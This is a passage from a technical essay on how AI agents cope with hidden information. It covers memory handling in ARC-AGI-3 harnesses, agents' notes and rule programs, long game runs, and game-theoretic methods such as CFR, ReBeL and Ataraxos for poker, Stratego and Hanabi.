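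Notes recovered only part of the loss. When the harness told GPT-6 Luna that it could include notes in each reply to carry forward, its success rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model used the fact every time its notes contained it, but they contained it in only 21.5% of episodes. It is hard to know in advance which detail will matter. When Lencevicius combined summaries with notes, the model succeeded in 92% of episodes in which it had worked out the fact from clues, but in only 43% of those in which it had seen the fact directly. Summaries may therefore preserve a model's own conclusions better than they preserve details.

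### ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between its turns. The grid shows most of the scene, but the agent isn't told what the actions do or how to win, so the hidden state is mainly the rules. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones, so an agent needs to remember the rules it has worked out.

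The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, runs from 0 to 100. It compares the number of actions an agent takes to clear each level with a human baseline, and gives more weight to later levels. An agent that forgets a rule can often test it again, but the extra actions lower its score.

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, while people could solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.8% on the games, despite scoring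 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of static puzzles.

These numbers exaggerate how fast the models themselves improved, because the harness changed too. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, published when the best score was still 1.5%, mentions that ARC Prize reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. A larger change came in September with GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted rise from 7.8% to 99.9% compares scores from different harnesses. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The table of results gives one score per model without naming the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to the score from the higher-scoring harness.

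### One model in two harnesses

The *Standard* harness treats every company's models alike. It sends back earlier observations and visible replies, discards private reasoning, and drops the oldest turns when the conversation gets too long. The *Provider Adapter* uses the memory features that each model's developer offers. For GPT-6 Astra, it retains the private reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for both on games that are not public, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

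| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run in the Provider Adapter also cost less than the best run in the Standard harness, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. At maximum effort in the Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so in this kind of game the model could discover hidden rules at least as efficiently as people do.

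In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra depended on what it chose to write down, and it developed a compact notation for its notes. In one game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, its coordinates, what it was carrying and the direction it faced. Other notes listed the lengths of moving parts and the order in which it planned to change them.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when researchers retained its reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. The model also produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI explains that without the retained reasoning, the model had to interpret the game afresh on every turn.

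### How much of the gap is memory?

Better memory may not fully explain GPT-6 Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness also puts them in an unfamiliar kind of conversation, and they might play badly partly for that reason. The two harnesses also differ in their prompts, since only the Standard one invites notes, and in how they pass messages to the model. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked some features. OpenAI's own experiment doesn't separate these causes, because it reports only the combined effect of its two settings.

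Lencevicius tried to separate them by changing one component at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games:

| Game | Standard: drop old turns, invite notes | Summarise old turns, invite notes | Summarise old turns, no invitation | Provider Adapter: summarise, retain reasoning, no invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 18 | 100 | 18 | 100 |
| SB26 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| R11L | 6 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
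| CD82 | 7 | 41 | 13 | 73 |
| Average | 9 | 63 | 36 | 72 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised the score in all four games and closed 86% of the average gap, without restoring the model's earlier reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and retaining the reasoning raised it by 36. Notes and retained reasoning probably serve much the same purpose, since both can carry the model's conclusions to the next turn, but Lencevicius did not test them together.

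These results are uncertain because most of them come from a single run. Two runs of FT09 in the Standard harness, with identical settings, scored 58 and 18. The score of 18 for FT09 without the invitation comes from a run that replaced an earlier one, which had scored 71. With the earlier score, retaining the reasoning would account for 35% of the gap instead of 57%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the Adapter was already known to do much better. The advantage of summaries over dropped turns looks better supported than the exact share of the gap due to reasoning.

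Each call to the model also took far longer in the Standard harness, and two of its four runs hit a 12-hour limit. The time limit can't explain most of the gap, though, because the harnesses were still 54 points apart when Lencevicius compared only the first 150 actions of every run.

GPT-6 Astra's scores with no reasoning support the same conclusion. At that setting, the model should produce little or no private reasoning for a harness to retain, yet the Adapter still scored 61.5 points higher. Something else must explain most of that difference. Compaction is the obvious candidate, though the message format could also contribute.

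In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop. A model that can't reason privately may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards after each action. At high effort, the model could work things out again on each turn, so it would lose less. This would also explain why the Adapter's scores hardly vary with effort. Comparing the length and content of the visible replies at each setting would test this explanation.

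Memory handling therefore seems to have caused much of the gap, but an agent can lose either evidence or its own reasoning. Dropping old turns can leave the model with too little information to identify the rules. If only its reasoning is discarded, the model still has the information but must repeat the inference every turn, which it may do badly or differently each time. The theory of POMDPs usually ignores this second problem because it assumes that an agent with the full history can make perfect use of it.

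### Writing the rules as a program

A model can also store what it has learned as code. For example, if a red block seems to slide until it hits a wall, the model can write a small program that uses this rule to predict the next grid after each action. It can then test plans in the program without taking actions in the game. A wrong prediction shows that the program's rules are wrong or incomplete.

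ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra playing games in a harness called PRO-LONG, which keeps a complete log of the game and lets the model run code. In a maze with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. Another program compared predictions with observations.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested how much it helps an agent to maintain a program of a game's rules. All four versions of the agent had files, a command line and Python. The first had to maintain only a written description of the game, and the second also had to maintain a working program of the rules. The third also received regular prompts to simplify its program, and the fourth also had to check that the program reproduced every recorded observation exactly. Rodionov ran them on the 25 public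 games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of effort.

The written description did better than the program alone in both tests with GPT-5.5. The fourth version, with exact checking, came first in every test, though sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources. Using a stronger model or more effort often made a bigger difference than switching versions. A program seems most useful when the agent tests it systematically, because an untested program can mislead the agent as easily as a wrong note.

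The check works like POMCP's filtering of sample states, except that the agent discards faulty rules instead of states. It suits ARC-AGI-3 because the games involve no chance and the agent sees every cell exactly. Noisy readings would keep it from working, as they do in POMCP. A program can pass the check and still be wrong about a situation the agent hasn't met.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version of Rodionov's agent that had only a written description completed every public level using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The same model had scored 13.3% on these games in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Rodionov's agent kept one continuous conversation per game and could write notes and short scripts, so the improvement came from tools as well as memory. GPT-5.6 Sol is also newer than the public games, and its training data may have included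 them. That could have raised all three scores, but it doesn't explain the large differences between them.

Several other harnesses have reached high scores, so the elaborate ones may not be necessary. Strands Agents, which built its own harness on PRO-LONG, cites a finding that searching a log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, at similar scores. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition on Kaggle, a machine learning contest site, entrants must use open-weight models offline. All three winners of the second milestone prize built on a fairly simple harness called the Duck, which runs Python, drops old turns, and carries forward a structured note with the model's ideas about the world, the goal, the actions and open questions. Lencevicius mentions one competitor who added layers to the Duck one at a time and found that almost none beat the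 original by more than chance.

Rules that one model has discovered can also help another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes a system in which GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a weaker model, scored 96.4 using those manuals. Because it didn't have to discover the rules, its score is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar games. But the result suggests that finding the rules is harder than applying them.

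### When saved experience helps and when it harms

Written notes can last far longer than a conversation. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task except to be curious. Every hour, the researchers cleared the conversation and reset the island, but let the agents keep their files. Each observation listed the position, size and colour of every object, which left the island's physics for the agents to discover.

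Afterwards, the agents had one hour for each of four tasks, and 13 identical agents with empty files attempted the same tasks. The island has 12 blocks, enough for two towers of five, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more blocks. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. On the fourth task, building the tallest possible tower, experience made little difference on average. Two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any newcomer's.

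Cloos and colleagues then edited the files to see which notes mattered. When they erased every mention of creating blocks from one agent's files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, with no change in the other tasks. Another agent had noted that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the designers hadn't known was possible. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point. But in the task that counted how many objects it got up there, it did better without the note, probably because it went back to carrying them, which was slower but more reliable.

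One of the weakest tower builders had a false note that placing blocks didn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. Its towers got significantly taller after the researchers erased the note. These edits are better evidence than a comparison of scores, because the edited and unedited agents differed only in their notes. However, the researchers tried the edits on only three agents.

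A false note is hard to correct because it can stop the agent from gathering evidence against it. If its notes say that blocks won't stay in place, the agent may stop placing them and so never see that they do. This resembles a belief that gives the true rules a probability of zero, except that the agent can still discover the truth by chance. One agent had recorded that the rock couldn't be placed, then tried again from higher up and succeeded. The agents rarely deleted anything from their files, which grew steadily over the 30 hours.

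Correct notes can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on computer tools that changed after the agents had learned to use them. Without earlier experience, the agents completed only 3–10% of the final tasks. Valid experience made these tasks possible, but outdated experience lost much of that benefit, whether the agents kept it in the conversation, a file, a searchable store or a reusable script. Agents that had used a tool more often relied more on what they remembered. Games rarely change their rules halfway through, so they give agents little practice at noticing when a note is out of date.

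An agent must also see a note when it needs it. In one *Continual-ARC* (2026) test, an agent had stored a written rule for every puzzle it had seen. Its harness showed it only six notes at a time and selected them without information about which puzzle was next. When puzzles came back, the harness showed the agent the right rule only 40 of 154 times.

A record of past games sometimes adds no measurable benefit. *AgenticSTS* (2026) describes an agent for Slay the Spire, a card game in which each attempt brings different cards and enemies. The agent won six games out of ten both with and without its store of summaries from earlier games. Ten games are too few to detect a modest benefit, but the agent may also have had little use for the summaries because the harness already supplies the current state of each fight.

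### Long games with hidden maps

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a new, randomly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. To reach the dragon, the agents had to collect rare materials in a second dimension, find an underground stronghold and use its portal to enter a third dimension. They succeeded in October 2026 after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

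The run tested long-term memory more than the ability to cope with a hidden map. The agents played without seeing the screen, using Mineflayer, a programming library that reports the blocks and creatures around a player, including blocks behind solid rock. Tessl's *World Interaction*, a guide to the library, shows that a program can look up the block at any coordinates in the part of the world the game has loaded. Finding what is in the player's line of sight requires a separate function. The agents could also read the dragon's internal state, including its health and the number of its current behaviour phase. DreamerV3, by contrast, had to find its diamonds from screen images.

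More distant places were still hidden, and one agent used an information-gathering action to find the stronghold. An item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. The agent threw two from different places, recorded their flight paths and calculated where the lines crossed. The crossing point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

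Each of the four agents compacted its conversation when it grew too long, and kept both private notes and notes shared with the team. Early on, one agent discovered a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function, and a fix for it later appeared in 655 programs written by all four. The notes also helped when one agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. Two agents told a third exactly where the items were and when they would disappear, and the third collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

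The agents struggled against the dragon even though the library showed them its health. It killed them 69 times, and about 21 hours had passed before one of them pointed out that crystals on nearby pillars kept restoring its health. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, so the delay more likely came from failing to connect available facts than from hidden state. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, on easy difficulty, so how often such a team would succeed is unknown.

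OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only images of the screen. The screen shows a small part of the game's map at a time, so the player has to remember routes, locked passages and places still to visit. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that manages its own memory. It started with no hand-made tools or earlier memories, built up its own notes and skills, and completed early to middle milestones in Pokémon Red and Emerald.

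In text games, keeping the full history has worked well so far. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) generates long text games with places and objects for the agent to discover. With the older model GPT-5, an agent that kept its whole history in the context window did best. It was also the best at exploring objects, because it could see from its history which ones it hadn't tried. Agents that stored their history in a database kept just as much, but retrieved only a fixed amount for each decision. The drawback of keeping everything in context is that total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, as it does for other transformers that store their whole past.

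Fast games leave less time for this. In the Minecraft run, each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. The agent spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program, while the monsters kept moving. ByteDance Seed's *Lumine* (2025) instead looks at the screen five times a second, issues keyboard and mouse commands 30 times a second, and reasons in words only when it needs to. It completed the five-hour opening storyline of Genshin Impact, an open-world adventure game.

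*ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of playing large commercial games between two systems. One reacts quickly to what is on the screen, while a slower one reasons about long-term goals and manages the memory. This lets the agent dodge an attack without waiting for a long chain of reasoning. But if the situation changes while the slower system is reasoning, its instructions may be out of date when they arrive.

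## When the hidden information belongs to another player

In poker and many other games, another player knows part of the hidden state. That player's actions give clues to it, but what they reveal depends on the player's policy. A big bet from someone who never bluffs means a strong hand, while the same bet from a habitual bluffer is much weaker evidence of one. The rules of poker define which bets a player may make, but not how often the player makes them with each hand, so the rules alone are not enough to compute a belief about an opponent's cards.

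### Information sets

An *information set* contains every course of play consistent with a player's history. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) put two courses of play in the same set if they give the player the same sequence of observations and actions. The player cannot tell the two apart, so a policy must treat them alike.

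An information set lists the possibilities but not their probabilities. In a POMDP, those probabilities follow from T and O. In a game, they also depend on the opponent's policy, which can be included in T if the player knows it and it never changes. But opponents rarely reveal their policies, and good opponents change them in response to what the player does.

### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's simplified poker, from 1950, is small enough to work out by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot and take one card. Anna acts first, and can either bet another chip or check, which means pass without betting. If she bets, Ben can call by adding a chip of his own, or fold and give up the pot. If she checks, Ben can also check, or he can bet, and Anna must then call or fold. Unless somebody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

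Suppose Ben has the queen and Anna bets. His information set contains two possibilities, that she has the jack or the king. She was equally likely to be dealt either card, so if she bets a jack with probability j and a king with probability k, Ben should believe that she has the king with probability k / (k + j). Counting the chip he put in at the start, calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding always loses 1.

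| How Anna bets | Ben's belief in the king | Value of calling | Value of folding | Ben's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every king, no jacks | 1 | −2 | −1 | fold |
| one jack for every three kings | 3/4 | −1 | −1 | either |
| every king and every jack | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | call |

Ben sees the same card and bet in all three rows. Only Anna's policy differs, and that difference changes both his belief and his best action.

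The middle row comes from a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which tests poker-playing agents on Kuhn poker, gives a family of equilibria for the game. Anna picks any α from 0 to 1/3, then opens with a bet with probability α if she holds a jack, 3α if she holds a king, and 0 if she holds a queen. When α is above 0 and Ben holds a queen, three quarters of the bets he faces come from a king, so he loses 1 chip on average whether he calls or folds.

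How often Ben calls still matters, because Anna could take advantage of a bad choice. In equilibrium, he calls with a queen one time in three. At that rate, Anna loses an average of 1 chip when she has a jack, whether she bets or checks. If Ben always folded the queen but otherwise played his equilibrium policy, Anna could bet every jack and check every king. Her average result would rise from a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand to a gain of 1/9.

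Both players therefore need to be unpredictable. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) points out that Kuhn poker has no equilibrium in which the players act without randomness. They sometimes bluff with the lowest card, and Anna may check a king as a trap. A single agent in a POMDP doesn't need randomness, because some deterministic policy with enough memory is always optimal.

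In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy also guarantees that Anna will lose no more than 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, whatever Ben does. If they take turns going first, an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average. But this policy can miss easy profits. If Ben folds every queen, an equilibrium Anna still loses exactly 1/18 on average, because her bluffs gain only as much as she loses when he folds to her kings instead of calling. To do better, she needs a model of Ben, and if that model is wrong, Ben can exploit her.

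### Learning from regret

In larger games, a program can approximate an equilibrium by playing against itself and keeping track of its *regret*, which is how much more a player would have gained by taking some action than by following its policy. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, does this separately at every information set. Each round has four steps:

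1. For each action, calculate the expected payoff if the player takes that action and both players otherwise follow their current policies.
2. Subtract the expected payoff of the current policy to get the regret for this round, and add it to a running total.
3. In the next round, choose each action with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose all actions equally often.
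4. Add the current policy to a running average.

If R(I, a) is the total regret for action a at information set I, step 3 sets the next policy to

π(a | I) ∝ max(R(I, a), 0)

Suppose Anna and Ben both start by acting at random. With a jack, betting is worth −0.5 chips to Anna, because Ben folds half the time, and checking is worth −1.25. Her policy averages −0.875, so her regret is 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. She therefore bets every jack in the second round. Ben has also learned, and now calls with every queen and king, so betting loses 2 chips, while checking and then folding would lose only 1. That round's regrets are 0 for betting and 1 for checking, which brings the totals to 0.375 and 0.625. In the third round, she bets a jack 37.5% of the time.

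(These figures leave out a factor of 1/3, the probability of getting a jack, which doesn't affect the proportions.)

The policies in individual rounds may keep swinging, but the average policy approaches an equilibrium. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) gives the correct average, which weights each round's policy at an information set by the probability that the player's own earlier choices would reach that set. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) reviews the guarantee that after T rounds the average is within a constant times 1/√T of an equilibrium. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many rounds, though CFR usually converges faster than that.

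CFR is called "counterfactual" because of how it weights the possibilities in an information set. It weights each one by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to it, and ignores how likely the player's own choices are to lead there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this keeps the updates from vanishing at information sets the player rarely visits. Without this weighting, if Anna's current policy never checked a queen, she could not learn what to do if she checked one and Ben bet.

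A variant called CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every round and gives later rounds more weight in the average. In the example, the total for checking a jack would go from 0 to 1 instead of from −0.375 to 0.625, so the bad early result would no longer count against checking. By 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta had used CFR+ to come very close to solving two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game against their strategy.

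### Why ordinary search fails

A chess program looks several moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it could reach, and chooses the move that leads to the best one. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. The winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every choice has an expected value of 0. Rock, for example, loses 1 point to paper 40% of the time and wins 2 points against scissors 20% of the time.

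A rock-paper-scissors program that looks one move ahead using equilibrium values finds that all three choices are worth 0. These values don't show that the right mixture is better than always playing rock, but an opponent who noticed the program always playing rock would always play paper. Rock is worth 0 only if the player doesn't choose it too often. In chess, the value of a move doesn't depend on how likely the player was to make it.

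Avoiding strategy fusion, as POMCP does, does not solve this problem. POMCP searches for a single best action in a world whose behaviour stays the same, but an opponent can adapt to the policy the search produces.

### Public belief states

Brown and colleagues solve the problem by searching over beliefs that both players share. They imagine a card game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise, then change it so that only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, 156 numbers in all. The referee then looks at the player's card and picks an action using the three probabilities for that card.

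Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each player holds each card. These 104 probabilities, together with the public record of the game, form a *public belief state*. If players know each other's policies, the game with the referee is strategically the same as the original, even though neither player has private information in it. In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state has a definite value, so an agent can search over these states.

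A public belief state is what an onlooker who knows both players' policies but sees no cards would believe after watching the game. In Kuhn poker with α = 1/3, an onlooker who saw Anna bet would believe she held a king with probability 3/4 and a jack with probability 1/4. If she bluffed more often, the same bet would lead to a different public belief state with a different value. A search using these states can therefore account for how likely each action was, which the rock-paper-scissors program could not do.

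Brown and colleagues built a program called ReBeL that learns by repeating these steps:

1. Build a game tree a few moves deep from the current public belief state.
2. Run CFR on the tree. At its lowest positions, use a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth under the public beliefs there, and update these estimates as the policies change.
3. Use the average values from CFR as training examples for the network.
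4. Choose one of the lowest positions, using the policies from a random round of CFR, and start again from there until the game ends.

In a real match, the opponent does not announce a policy, so the program has to assume one. Using the policy that CFR has just calculated for the opponent can go badly wrong. If the calculation is slightly off and gives 40.01% rock and 39.99% paper, always playing paper is a best response. An opponent who expected this would choose scissors and win 2 points every time. ReBeL instead assumes the policies from a randomly chosen round of CFR. A single search may then produce a policy such as always playing rock, but Brown and colleagues proved that the policies average out to approximately an equilibrium if the network is accurate enough.

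### From poker to larger games

ReBeL followed several poker programs that combined search with equilibrium calculations. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that recalculated its policy at every decision, using a value network trained on randomly generated beliefs. Libratus, which beat four professionals in January 2017, used a simplified version of the game until near the end of a hand and recalculated only then. Pluribus (2019) beat elite players in games with more than two players. Where its search stopped, it let each player choose among several policies calculated in advance.

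ReBeL used much less expert knowledge of poker. It beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 0.165 ± 0.069 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands. *Student of Games* (2021) extended the combination of learning, search and game theory to a single algorithm that plays poker, chess, Go and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose position is mostly hidden.

These methods become impractical when there is too much hidden information. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, and two players' hands can combine in about 1.6 million ways. In fog-of-war chess, players see only the squares that their pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that a player's information set often contains a million positions and can contain a billion.

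The player also has to consider what the opponent might believe, and what the opponent might think the player believes. Each step of this reasoning adds more positions, and the full set can contain 10¹⁸. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two positions that look unrelated but are linked by nine such steps.

Their program, Obscuro, stops this chain after a few steps. It stores every position that fits its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them for each search. It also drops a position kept from its earlier calculations if the player knows that the opponent knows that the player has ruled it out. A fast version of CFR then solves the remaining game while the program adds further moves to it. Obscuro evaluates new positions with Stockfish, a chess engine that treats the whole board as visible. QMDP relies on a similar assumption, but Obscuro uses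 it only at the edge of its search.

Leaving out positions can, in theory, lead to mistakes, so Obscuro comes with no guarantee. Running on ordinary consumer hardware, it still beat the top-ranked player on chess.com by 16 games to 4. It also won 97 of 100 completed games against other human players. Obscuro scored 70% against a version of itself that randomised more freely, probably because its approximate policies give small probabilities to bad moves. It therefore chooses among at most three moves, and often plays just one.

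### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until the piece fights another. Obscuro lists all the possible chess positions, but a program cannot do the same in Stratego because the opponent can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned to play Stratego through self-play, without search. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on Gravon, a Stratego website. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this ranking is weak evidence of how DeepNash compares with the best human players. Most strong players had already left Gravon, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed policy that they could study.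 DeepNash later lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. Its main opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Games played in training | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
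| Demonstration games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |
| Against Niemeijer | lost to him in the 2023 demonstration | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |

Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other, because DeepMind said that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The cost for DeepNash is also an estimate, based partly on one researcher's memory of how long training took. But Ataraxos's match against Niemeijer was a demanding test, because he knew that its policy would not change and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of all 20 games, notes that another world champion considered this a large handicap for the program.

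Ataraxos trains a separate network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, rather than calculating a public belief state. The network learns from self-play games in which the correct answers are available. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out the candidate moves for up to 40 turns, and estimates how good the resulting positions are. It then shifts its learned policy moderately towards the moves that did well and samples a move from the new policy.

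The shift has to be moderate because a move that does well against the current policy may do badly once the opponent adapts, which is much the same reason the rock-paper-scissors search fails. The learned policy rated 2,095 without search and 2,218 with the full search. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the learned policy, the rating fell to 1,733, lower than without search.

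The belief network assumes that opponents play like Ataraxos, which people don't, but Ataraxos still beat Niemeijer. Replacing the network with beliefs suited to an opponent who moves at random lowered Ataraxos's rating by only about 70 points, and the two ratings' margins of error overlap. A good general policy seems to have mattered more than an accurate belief about the opponent's pieces.

Sokota and colleagues also applied their methods to Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces on each side. Ataraxos first played without search and beat three of the world's top four players, including Niemeijer, whom it beat 26–21 with 3 draws. With search, it beat him 31–14 with 5 draws, even though he had learned about its opening arrangements in the earlier series.

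### Do games with hidden information need special algorithms?

When two copies of a program learn by playing each other, their strategies may cycle without settling. In rock-paper-scissors, playing too much rock teaches the opponent to play paper, which makes scissors attractive, and so on. Many researchers therefore thought standard reinforcement learning would fail at imperfect-information games, and they designed algorithms based on CFR and other methods from game theory.

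Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They compared four specialised algorithms with three generic *policy-gradient* methods, which make an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. One of these is PPO, a standard choice for training robots and game players. All three generic methods have settings that reward some randomness and limit how much each update changes the policy, and both kinds of setting can dampen the circling.

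The comparison used five games, including versions of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. Rudolph and colleagues measured *exploitability*, the average amount the best possible opponent would win if the players took turns going first. Over 7,000 training runs, none of the specialised algorithms outperformed the generic ones, and most did clearly worse. The method behind DeepNash matched the generic algorithms in a few cases.

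Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are similar and that each run was fairly short, at 10 million steps. They also chose the range of settings to test, and they expected the generic methods to win. Longer training or better settings might help the specialised algorithms. But results in larger games also favour generic methods. Ataraxos learned with a policy-gradient method, though four of the same researchers worked on it.

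*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays Generals.io, a real-time strategy game that hides much of the map. The program trained for seven days on four graphics processors, using a plain policy-gradient method and a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It then beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. AlphaStar had already shown that learning without search could produce expert play in StarCraft II, but it used far greater resources.

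There is also some theoretical support. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that a policy-gradient method can approach an equilibrium of a modified game that rewards randomness. The guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

This is encouraging for robotics, where engineers already use methods such as PPO. They may not need a completely different kind of training when other people or machines hold some of the hidden information, but their robots would still need enough realistic practice against those people or machines.

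### Hanabi and the problem of strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players can't see their own cards. The team tries to build five coloured stacks in order, using a limited number of clues. A partner can infer more from a good clue than its literal meaning. If Ben tells Anna that one of her cards is red, she can consider why he chose that clue now and infer that he probably wants her to play the card.

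Partners can agree on conventions to pack more information into each clue. For instance, a clue about colour could mean "play this card" and a clue about a number could mean "keep it". The opposite convention would work just as well, and programs that learn together can settle on either one. Programs from separate training runs often play badly together because they have learned different conventions and misread each other's clues. People may also find these conventions baffling.

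The problem does not arise in the same way in Kuhn poker, because any of Anna's equilibrium policies is safe against Ben, even if he expected a different one. In any two-player zero-sum game, players can choose their equilibrium policies independently and still get the guaranteed result. In cooperative games, however, partners can each follow an excellent policy and fail because the policies don't match.

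Ataraxos set new records in Hanabi, with average scores between 24.4 and 24.9 out of 25, depending on the number of players. It played nine out of ten three-player games perfectly. Its partners were copies of itself, so these scores measure how well it can coordinate with players who share its conventions, not how quickly it could understand an unfamiliar player.

### Weather, drivers and attackers

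A machine that works alone needs few of these skills. The wind does not change when a balloon reveals its destination, so the balloon's controller can estimate the wind from a weather model and onboard readings. It gains nothing by bluffing or choosing a height at random. A controller that treated the wind as an opponent might avoid some disasters, but it would spend much of its time guarding against gusts that almost never come.

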